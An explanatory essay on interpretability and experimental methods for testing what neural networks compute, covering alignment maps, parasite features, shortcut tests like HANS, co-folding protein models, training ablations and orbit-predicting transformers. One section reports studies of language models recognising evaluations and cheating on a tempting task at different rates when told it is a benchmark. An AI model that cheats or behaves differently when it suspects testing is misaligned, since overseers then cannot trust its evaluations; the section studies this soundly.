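In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

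- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that, if rounding is ignored, transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second one.

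The theorem holds because an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Each input has its own activations, so the map can identify the input from them and fill in the values the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, it can convert the result into activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer. The map therefore performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only needs to have distinct activations for each input and be able to produce each output.

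A theorem about what maps could exist does not show that training would find them, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. For the Mary-and-John task, they used an algorithm with one variable, which records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because these models could not do the task. The algorithm could also be aligned, less accurately, with the two smallest models after training, although they still could not do the task.

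Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with the most complex map was nearly perfect at every training step, even before the largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With rotations, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Results were similar for the puzzle about matching pairs, where non-linear maps reached an IIA of over 80% in an untrained network. In trained networks, a difference between layers that was visible with rotations disappeared with non-linear maps.

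Sutter and colleagues describe a "non-linear representation dilemma" in mapping a network's activations to an algorithm. There is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which researchers could miss if they allow only rotations of the activations. But if they allow any map, they could find the algorithm in every network, including random ones. Probing has long had the same difficulty, since a powerful probe may learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activations.

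### Parasite features

Rotations can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simple map can join two unrelated directions into a variable that the network does not use. All four researchers who proved the 2025 theorem worked on the paper.

Suppose a language model writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. It also records the subject's gender, which it uses to choose between "he" and "she" but never between "is" and "are". One layer stores gender as 3 for feminine and −3 for masculine, and stores number as −1 for singular. The model writes "are" when the value for number is above 0. "The woman" is then stored as (3, −1) and "the man" as (−3, −1).

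Now take a false hypothesis, that the model uses singular verbs for masculine subjects and plural verbs for feminine ones. Swapping the gender value between the two inputs leaves the verb unchanged. Swapping the number value does too, because it is −1 in both. But suppose the researcher rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees and swaps the coordinate that lies halfway between gender and number:

- The gender values of the two inputs differ by 6, and the number values do not differ.
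- The swap splits the difference equally, adding 3 to each of the man's values.
- "The man" moves from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the verb becomes plural.

In the other direction, "the woman" moves from (3, −1) to (0, −4), and the verb stays singular. Swaps between the genders therefore give exactly the verbs the false hypothesis predicts.

The arithmetic is the same as in the subspace illusion, but nothing here has to be dormant or disconnected. The model uses number all the time and may use gender elsewhere, so we can't use an argument about nullspaces to decide whether such a feature is faithful. Sutter and colleagues say it is unfaithful, because the alignment map created the link between gender and verb number.

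The rotation works in this example because the gender values are far apart. If they were 0.5 and −0.5, the swap would move the number value only from −1 to −0.5, and the verb would stay singular. A linear map that can stretch as well as rotate could enlarge the gender difference until the verb changed. The paper proves that linear maps can create a parasite feature whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. It proves the same for rotations under stricter conditions, including a wider separation.

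The researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. After rotating all the activations, the maps could stretch and mix just two coordinates. With these maps, they could align the false rule about gender and verbs with Pythia-1B, and the effect held on sentences not used in training. Rotations alone had a weaker effect in that model, but in GPT-2 Medium they worked about as well as the more flexible maps.

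The model's ordinary answers already contradict the rule in this example, so it would not mislead anyone. Addition is a more realistic test. Llama-3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, so its answers are consistent with a method that carries a 1 from the ones column. Mueller and colleagues had proposed the carry as a plausible variable in their benchmark, but rotations did not find it reliably. With the more flexible map, swapping in a different carry usually changed the sum by 10, as it would if the model used the carrying method.

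The researchers then used the same method to look for variables that could not plausibly exist. They trained maps so that swapping the carry would change the sum by each amount from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. Each of these swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time. No normal method of addition carries a 7, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries.

As a further check, they removed the two dimensions found by the map. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. The model therefore seems to make little use of those dimensions when it adds. The paper acknowledges that redundant components might compensate for the loss, and leaves open the possibility that the model carries digits but stores the carry non-linearly.

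### Features that change with the wording

Experiments based on sparse autoencoders or transcoders can also mislead because researchers choose what to intervene on by reading features from a second network, which only approximates the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined how stable these features are when a sentence is reworded. In one example, rewording replaced features about cultivating a pathogen with features about workplace culture.

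One experiment replaced one word with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer of GPT-2, roughly 16 of the 20 stayed the same for a transcoder, but only 8 or 9 did for a sparse autoencoder. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 11 stayed the same for the transcoder and about 2 for the sparse autoencoder.

Testing examples cannot rule out a worse rewording that was not tested, so Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification, which calculates a guarantee for a whole region of possible activations. Even after they retrained a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder to match the model more closely across such regions, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were guaranteed to remain. The autoencoder may not be the cause, because replacing a single word with a synonym also changed the model's own next-word prediction in 21% of cases. Still, an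 intervention that confirms a feature's role on one prompt is weak evidence about its role when the same request is worded differently.

### Which remedies help?

Allowing only simple alignment maps prevents the lookup-table problem but not the subspace illusion, which Makelov and colleagues produced with a single direction. It makes parasite features less common without ruling them out. However, simple maps miss whatever the network stores in a more complicated form.

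Held-out tests detect maps that have memorised their training examples, provided the test inputs are different enough. The non-linear maps for the Mary-and-John task worked on new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the names were also new. Parasite features can pass even this stricter test. In another experiment with Llama, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to control whether the model called a review positive or negative by swapping the topic between food and entertainment. With nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, the swap still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. The distinction between food and entertainment is real and carries over to new words, but the model has no link from it to the verdict.

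Comparing the result with random networks identifies maps that would succeed on any network. But *Dead Salmons* calls this kind of comparison "a low bar", and parasite features would probably pass it. A random network has no direction that reliably controls whether a verb is singular or plural, so a trained network would score higher even though the supposed variable is false.

The main remedy for overdetermination is to use a more varied set of interventions. Ablating the muzzle and hoof detectors both separately and together can distinguish explanations that ablating only one detector cannot. Swaps between inputs usually distinguish explanations better than ablations do, but incompatible explanations can still have equally high IIA. Researchers also do not know in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations.

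Richer interventions can also expose parasite features. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane their map had found, instead of only swapping values between inputs. For the false gender rule, the inputs differed along one diagonal of the plane, while the verb changed along the other. For the real rule, in which a singular or plural subject determines the verb, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. Another useful control is to search for an implausible variable, such as a carried 7, which requires no knowledge of the network's geometry.

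A parasite feature can still be useful to someone who only wants to control a model, because the intervention changes the output. The carry swap reliably makes Llama's answer 10 too low or too high, but it does not establish that Llama adds by carrying.

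## What can be established by changing only the inputs?

To edit activations, a researcher has to decide where a variable is stored and what to replace it with, and either choice can produce a false result. Experiments on inputs avoid both choices because the network runs normally, but the inputs are difficult to choose. Since edited prompts don't interfere with the network's computation, their results are also useful for checking interpretability tools.

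An input is informative only if the rules a network might be following give different answers for it. For example, a model might be asked to judge whether one sentence follows from another. If the first is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", the right answer is yes, but a model that only checked whether every word of the second sentence appears in the first would also answer yes. Swapping the nouns in the first sentence gives "The actor was paid by the judge". The right answer is now no, but the word-checking rule still gives yes because the words are the same.

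The swap changes who paid whom and keeps the length, vocabulary and grammar the same. If the experimenter had also replaced "judge" with "magistrate", a different answer might be due only to the rarer word.

Many networks also produce different outputs on different runs with the same input, so comparing one run before the change with one run after proves little. Suppose a model answers yes in 50% of runs on one prompt and 60% on another. With 20 runs of each, chance alone typically moves the difference by about 16 percentage points, enough to hide the real gap of 10. An experimenter needs about 390 runs of each prompt to detect that gap four times out of five at the usual 5% significance threshold.

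### A test for shortcuts in language

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used this method on models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected three shortcuts:

- A sentence implies any other sentence built from its words.
- A sentence implies any unbroken run of words within it. This would make "The doctor near the actor danced" imply "The actor danced".
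- A sentence implies any complete clause within it. This would make "If the artist slept, the actor ran" imply "The artist slept".

The standard training set, MNLI, contained little evidence against these shortcuts. The word-overlap shortcut gave the right answer in 2,158 examples and the wrong one in only 261. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right with another shortcut, treating such a negation as a sign of contradiction.

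The test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Each shortcut gives the right answer on half of its pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. To make the test fair, McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that models could not answer by spotting absurd sentences. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction.

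They tested four models, including BERT, then among the best at this task. All four did well on MNLI's own test data. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but when it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so accuracy this low shows that the models were consistently giving the shortcut's answer.

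The results show that the models had not learned the correct rules of inference, but they don't fully identify the rules the models learned instead. BERT was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on 0% of pairs that swapped the subject and object. A pure word-overlap rule would score 0% on both. BERT therefore seems to have used word order in some constructions and ignored it in others.

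### Have protein models learned physics?

Researchers can apply the same kind of test to networks used in science. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. Many proteins have a pocket where a small molecule, called a ligand, can bind, and many drugs are ligands. Co-folding models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, take the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure as input and predict the position of every atom in the combined structure, or complex.

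Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if the ligand's atoms are, on average, within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their measured positions. On a common benchmark, AlphaFold 3 achieved this for about 81% of complexes, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. One explanation is that AlphaFold 3 has learned the physics of binding: opposite charges attract, hydrogen bonds hold molecules together, and atoms cannot overlap. Another is that it recognises a familiar kind of protein and puts the ligand where similar ligands usually go. Either approach does well on natural complexes, because real ligands obey physics.

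In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) looked for inputs on which the two rules give different predictions. They tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the binding pocket help hold it in place.

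The experimenters changed the 11 amino acids closest to ATP in three ways. Replacing them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain, removed most of the attraction. Replacing them with phenylalanine, which has a bulky, water-repelling ring, also filled the space where ATP would sit. The third version replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

Other tests changed the ligand but not the protein. One series added methyl groups to glucose one at a time. Each group takes up space and removes a hydrogen bond. Another series replaced ATP's phosphates with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel.

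Masters and colleagues checked their expectations with physics simulations that estimate how likely a ligand is to be bound.

| Change | Chance of being bound in simulation | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None (ATP in CDK2) | 61% | All four models placed ATP in the pocket |
| Pocket side chains removed | 42% | All four kept ATP in much the same position |
| Pocket filled with bulky rings | 0% | Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold kept ATP entirely inside; the others kept it in or near the pocket |
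| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | All four kept ATP in the pocket, several with overlapping atoms |
| None (glucose in its protein) | 91% | All four placed glucose in the pocket |
| One methyl group on glucose | 81% | Only Chai-1 moved it out |
| Two or more methyl groups | 6% or less | AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold moved it out gradually; Boltz-1 kept it close to the pocket |
| Positive groups on ATP | 0% | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out at the highest charge; the others barely moved it |

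The filled pocket and the dissimilar amino acids provide the clearest evidence against the physics explanation. Removing the side chains is a weaker test. In the simulation, ATP was still bound 42% of the time because it kept some contacts with the protein's backbone, so a prediction that left it in the pocket was not an obvious mistake.

Masters and colleagues say Chai-1 responded to the first methyl group as expected, but in their own simulation glucose was still bound 81% of the time at that point, so Chai-1 moved it out too early. Its prediction then hardly changed when ATP became positively charged, which should have had a much larger effect. A researcher who had tested only heavily methylated glucose might have concluded that Chai-1 had learned how binding works.

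The models seem to have learned some chemistry. When the changes introduced a tryptophan, an amino acid with flat rings, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 predicted that part of ATP would stack against it, which is a favourable arrangement. But they also predicted that ATP would stay in a pocket it should have left.

The complex of CDK2 and ATP was in the training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the pocket changes on one that was not, MEK1 with an inhibitor. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 predicted nearly the same position for the inhibitor each time. RoseTTAFold failed even on the unchanged protein, so its MEK1 results can't be used to judge the effect of the mutations. MEK1 is still somewhat similar to the training data, because it belongs to the same large protein family as CDK2.

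They also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard test set. Among predictions with high confidence scores, 78% were correct for the unchanged proteins. After the pocket changes, between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position. AlphaFold 3 therefore responded to many of the mutations, but it left the ligand in place in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly. The reported simulations cover only CDK2 and the glucose protein, so the assumption that the ligand should leave the pocket in the 285 complexes rests on general chemistry.

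Co-folding models might have learned some physics and still failed these tests. Besides the protein's own sequence, most of them receive an alignment, a set of related sequences found by searching a database. Masters and colleagues point out that changing a few amino acids probably leaves the search results the same. The network would then receive a mutated sequence along with strong evidence of the original protein, and that evidence might override the physics it has learned. Running the mutated proteins without an alignment would help to test this explanation, though it might also make the predictions worse for other reasons.

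### Accuracy on unfamiliar complexes

If the models rely on familiarity, they should do worse on natural complexes that differ from their training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested this on 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cutoff. For each one, they identified the most similar complex in the training data, comparing both the pocket and the ligand's position in it. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a fourth model, Protenix, were all more accurate on complexes with greater similarity to the training data.

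This is a correlation, since nobody changed the similarity while holding the rest fixed. Unfamiliar complexes might simply be harder. To check, Škrinjar and colleagues gave a physics-based docking program the correct shape and location of the pocket. The program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the unfamiliar ones do not seem to be physically harder. The researchers also copied the ligand's position from the most similar training complex. For familiar complexes, this simple copying came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy, especially when they scored only the ligand's position.

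Bad luck in sampling doesn't explain the trend either. Co-folding models start from random noise and can give a different structure each time, so Škrinjar and colleagues generated 25 predictions per complex. Even the best of the 25, chosen by comparison with the correct structure, became less accurate as similarity fell.

Newer versions of Boltz have the same problem. Boltz-1x steers its predictions away from physically implausible structures, which fixed most of the overlapping atoms and similar errors, but its accuracy depended just as much on similarity to the training data. Boltz-2 was trained on more than 25,000 additional database entries but showed no visible improvement on unfamiliar complexes. Škrinjar and colleagues mention promising results on such complexes from machine-learning methods that start from physics-based docking.

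Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, partly disagree. They tested Boltz-1x on 253 complexes involving GPCRs, a major class of drug targets, and found no clear relation between accuracy and similarity to the training data. Some predictions for unfamiliar proteins and ligands were very accurate, and some for familiar ones were poor. But they deliberately left out protein families that Boltz had trained on, which narrowed the range of similarity and made a trend harder to see. They also measured protein and ligand similarity separately, and Škrinjar and colleagues had found that such measures miss many cases where a similar ligand sits in a similar pocket.

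Zhang and colleagues' comparison with Boltz-2 fits the memorisation explanation better. Boltz-2 improved mostly on the 73 complexes that had since entered its training data, and was not significantly better on the other 180. Physics-based docking corrected 45 of 84 cases in which Boltz-1x had found the right pocket but misplaced the ligand. This suggests that the predictions lacked physical information that was available, though Zhang works at Schrödinger, which sells the docking software.

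### What failing and passing establish

A clear failure can refute a general claim about a network. If a model keeps ATP in a pocket with no room for it, the model does not place ligands according to physics in general, however well it does on natural proteins. The refutation holds only if the experimenter is right about what the rule implies, as the pocket without side chains shows. It also applies to the whole system tested, including any database search that supplies part of the input.

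Passing a test is weaker evidence, because every rule that gives the same answers on the tested inputs remains possible. Suppose a task has ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible inputs. If a network gives the right answer on 1,000 of them, each of the remaining 24 could have either answer, so 2²⁴ rules, or nearly 17 million, still fit. Most of these would be too bizarre to take seriously, but copying the nearest known complex is a sensible rule, and years of tests on natural complexes did not rule it out.

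Running a network on more inputs helps only if the plausible rules it might have learned predict different outputs for those inputs. AlphaFold 3 scored about 81% on one benchmark, but Škrinjar and colleagues report that 87% of the benchmark's complexes closely resembled something in the training data. The score is therefore little help in determining whether the model learned physics or copied from its training data.

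Whether a network passes or fails a test does not show how it computes its answer. One of the models in the HANS study receives no information about word order, so its near-zero scores must come from treating the sentence as a collection of words. Another, ESIM, receives the word order but had similar scores. The models' designs reveal this difference, but the test alone would not have. Similarly, the protein experiments do not show whether AlphaFold 3 recognises CDK2 from the mutated sequence or from the alignment, or where in the network it does so.

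### Are impossible inputs a fair test?

No natural protein has a pocket lined with 11 phenylalanines, and the structures used to train co-folding models show ligands that did bind. A developer could reasonably object that training did not teach the models what to do when a ligand should not bind. The same objection applies to ablation and word deletion.

Failure on an impossible protein does not refute the claim that AlphaFold 3 predicts natural complexes well. But the laws of physics apply to unnatural molecules too, so a model that had learned them should handle such molecules. The models could also have placed the ligand anywhere on the protein's surface, so the format did not force them to leave it in the pocket.

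Impossible inputs are a poor guide to how often a model will fail in practice. A gradual series is more useful because it shows how far inputs can depart from familiar ones before predictions fail. The glucose series comes close to a gradual one, since one methyl group is a modest change of the kind chemists often make. The results on new natural complexes are also useful because they show dependence on familiar data without any impossible molecules.

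### When the model may recognise the test

Language models pose a further problem that protein models do not, because they may behave differently when an unusual prompt looks like a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

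That figure does not show that the suspicion changed what the model did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the activations of some layers distinguish tests from ordinary use in every model it studied, but information in a network's activations need not affect its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

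The best way to find out is another input experiment. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small study that its author calls very tentative, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

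Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured did. A correct description and an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

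Editing a prompt may change both the intended factor and how much the prompt looks like a test. Comparing the edited prompt with an equally artificial one that lacks the factor can separate the two effects. But if a model behaves differently in all tests than it does in ordinary use, comparing tests will not reveal the difference, so the experimenter also needs evidence from ordinary use.

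## What can be established by changing the training?

Input experiments can show that the cow classifier relies on grass, but not why it learned to. To find out why, researchers compare training runs that differ in one respect, such as the examples, the architecture, the length of training or the random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the examples.

### The case for studying training

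Biderman and colleagues argue that an explanation of a finished model covers one set of weights, while an account of the training process applies to every model the process produces. They cite findings that looked different once researchers had followed the training. For example, certain neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of object, so they seemed a promising way to interpret the network. Later work found that these neurons harm performance, and then traced them to an early stage of training. It would be hard to guess from the finished network alone that they are left over from that stage.

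Researchers can also change the course of training. Language models develop an internal representation of syntax quite suddenly, and their grammar improves soon afterwards. Both changes might have had a common cause, so one group altered when the representation appeared and confirmed that the representation caused the improvement in grammar.

Comparing related models helps show which details of an explanation are worth reporting. In one comparison across model sizes and checkpoints (copies saved during training), the general mechanism for a task stayed much the same, but the neurons involved kept changing. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a claim like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an implementation detail.

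One proposal is to judge progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces a chosen property. Its proponents admit that someone could do any of this without understanding it, for instance by trying enough recipes. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic that researchers can gain that understanding too, because the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and anyone running the training can record every weight. But the theory they expect would mostly describe coarse averages. They compare it to physics, and leave the study of particular mechanisms to interpretability, which they compare to biology.

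### Removing examples and retraining

A network that learns something without seeing a direct example of it must have worked it out from other data. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* to test an old claim about how children learn grammar. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, English speakers move "will", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, rather than "did", the first auxiliary in the sentence. Most questions children hear fit both a rule of moving the main clause's auxiliary and a rule of moving the first one. Some linguists argue that sentences that fit only the main-clause rule are too rare to learn from, so part of grammar must be innate.

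The researchers built training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, and removed the sentences that could distinguish the two rules. They did the same for reflexives, where "The boy said the girl likes herself" is right and "himself" is wrong. In a second version they put such sentences back at their natural rate (about 0.2% of sentences for questions and 0.07% for reflexives), keeping the total number of sentences equal. They trained small transformers from scratch on each version, with three seeds, and checked how often the models assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

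| Training words | Questions, examples removed | Questions, examples kept | Reflexives, examples removed | Reflexives, examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.7% | 55.0% | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| 30 million | 54.7% | 53.3% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| 50 million | 53.8% | 54.1% | 65.1% | 62.1% |

Removing the direct examples made little difference. For reflexives, this is decent evidence that the models learned from indirect evidence, because accuracy rose with more text even without the direct examples. The result for questions is much weaker because accuracy was barely above chance in both versions and did not rise with more text, so there was hardly any knowledge for the removal to damage. A far simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four scored 60.7% on questions after training on the filtered 10-million-word set. That model cannot represent a main clause, yet it scored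 higher than the transformer, so a score a little above 50% on this test does not show that a model has learned the structural rule.

Deleting sentences also changes the proportions of what remains. English allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" Transformers trained on 50 million words were better at this distinction with the filtering (84.9%) than without it (75.2%). Yang and colleagues suggest this is because removing so many ordinary questions left those containing "wanna" as a larger share of the rest.

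A good control therefore removes the same amount of other text. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) did this with recordings of the speech around ten children. Models trained without a child's own utterances predicted new speech worse than models trained with the same amount of speech removed at random, with an error of 9.76 bits per word against 9.50. They did worse for all ten children. The two kinds of model scored about the same on two grammar tests, so the experiment found no sign that the children's own speech helped with grammar.

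The result can also depend on what counts as having learned a construction. In "He can't walk, let alone run", running must be harder than walking. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) trained models on a child-scale amount of text after removing "let alone" and, in some versions, related phrases such as "much less". It concludes that models of this size generalise to the construction's form but not to its meaning. The trained models scored 4.9% on the test of meaning, while GPT-4.1 scored 94.0%.

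### Withholding one skill from a chess model

A language model normally learns from its error at every position in a text. Researchers can leave text in the training data, instead of deleting it, and ignore the model's errors on it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games but ignored their errors whenever the player to move was in check, which was about 7% of the time. The replies to check stayed in the models' input, but the models were never trained to predict them. Ignoring the same share of errors at random positions did not delay the models in learning to reply to check.

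A model trained this way gave about half of its probability to moves that would have been legal without the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. Among the legal replies, the move it gave the highest probability was the one actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% by chance. The model had learned from other positions what a good move looks like, but had not learned that a player must answer a check.

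Since these models still had access to other players' replies, the researchers also trained some on games in which no check ever occurs. To test what those models had learned, they found pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where only the first move is legal in one position and only the second is legal in the other. A model that did not use the board position would rank the same move higher both times and never get both right. The models trained without checks had learned part of how to escape one: the smallest got both right in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93–97% for normally trained models.

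Marosi and Antal then restored the missing corrections. Models trained from the most advanced checkpoints reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the training text that a new model needed, or 3–8% counting some preparatory steps on other positions. To test whether an advanced model learns any new rule quickly, they taught the same models a scrambled rule, in which a fixed code replaced each correct reply with another move. The two rules were equally hard for new models. The partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much text for the scrambled rule as for the real one, which means that much of the saving came from something they had already learned about real chess.

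Further training can also distinguish networks that look alike in ordinary tests. Some models learned to respond to checks in chess, then lost the skill through training that made the right answers less likely. Models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much text to acquire it as models that had once had it, even when both started from the same score. Some of the models that had lost the skill recovered most of it within 12 training steps on positions without check, so the knowledge was still in their weights despite the low score.

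The approach also works at a larger scale. A model with 7 billion parameters was trained with only 3% of the usual documents about the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on the full data. After the missing documents were restored, it closed half of that gap using 2.1% of the text the other model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

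### A transformer that predicts orbits

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, the force that also makes objects fall and causes tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

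They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On new orbits, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Planets often move little between observations, so a more informative comparison is with a guess that the planet stays put. The model's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's.

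To find out what lay behind the predictions, Vafa and colleagues developed what they call an inductive-bias probe. They fine-tune copies of the whole network on small new datasets and examine how each copy generalizes to other inputs. This differs from the usual kind of probe, which is a small model trained on a network's activations. Many rules fit a small dataset, so the rules a network tends to learn give some evidence of the assumptions it had before fine-tuning.

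Their simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions. The network reads sequences of steps, starting from position 1. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The experimenter gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, and asks it to label other sequences. After repeating this with 100 different labellings, the experimenter computes two scores:

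- Respecting states (R-IB) is the share of pairs ending in the same state that get the same prediction.
- Distinguishing states (D-IB) is 1 minus the share of pairs ending in different states that get the same prediction.

A network that always outputs 1 respects states perfectly but does not distinguish them at all. Two different positions receive the same random label half the time, so even a perfect network would have a raw D-IB of 0.5. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

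The other test case was the board game Othello, where the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. In the table, "untrained" means a network with random weights that received the same fine-tuning.

| Transformer | Respecting states | Distinguishing states |
|---|---|---|
| Five positions, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five positions, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
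| Othello, trained | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The trained Othello transformer's preferred moves were legal 99.9% of the time, yet it did no better than the untrained one on the first score and clearly worse on the second. One reason seems to be that networks trained to predict moves treat boards with the same legal next moves as alike. A network fine-tuned to draw the board often drew a wrong one that had exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

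Despite these scores, the transformer had clearly learned something else useful about the board. When the trained and untrained transformers were fine-tuned to identify which player had more pieces, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

### Five laws of gravity

For planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so the researchers compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. After fitting a small dataset, the oracle makes similar predictions for orbits in similar states. The fine-tuned transformers often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

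A more concrete test used force. Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to output the force on planets in our own solar system, giving it the right answer at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit had length 1, which meant that the network needed only distance and direction. Its predictions were still poor, while an oracle given the same answers predicted the forces well.

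They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions, calling each sample a galaxy. The formulas could combine addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
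|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of these formulas do not contain the distance. With the oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law all five times, so the method can recover the law from predictions that follow it.

The researchers supplied the force at two points of every test orbit. Without those values the task might have been unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not work out the mass, and hence the force, from the positions. With them, the network only had to work out how force changes with distance, since the masses stay the same along an orbit. The researchers also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and symbolic regression still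 returned an incorrect formula, *m*₁ / exp(*r*).

Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which seems to be a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The five samples were drawn at random from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, and when no simple formula fits, small differences between samples can change which formula it returns. The results therefore show that the force predictions did not follow Newton's law, but not that the network had five other laws.

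### Changing the recipe

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the training to find out why the transformer had failed. They began with how the earlier model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random initial vector. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but at the start of training their vectors are no more alike than any other two, so the network has to learn the order of the bins from data.

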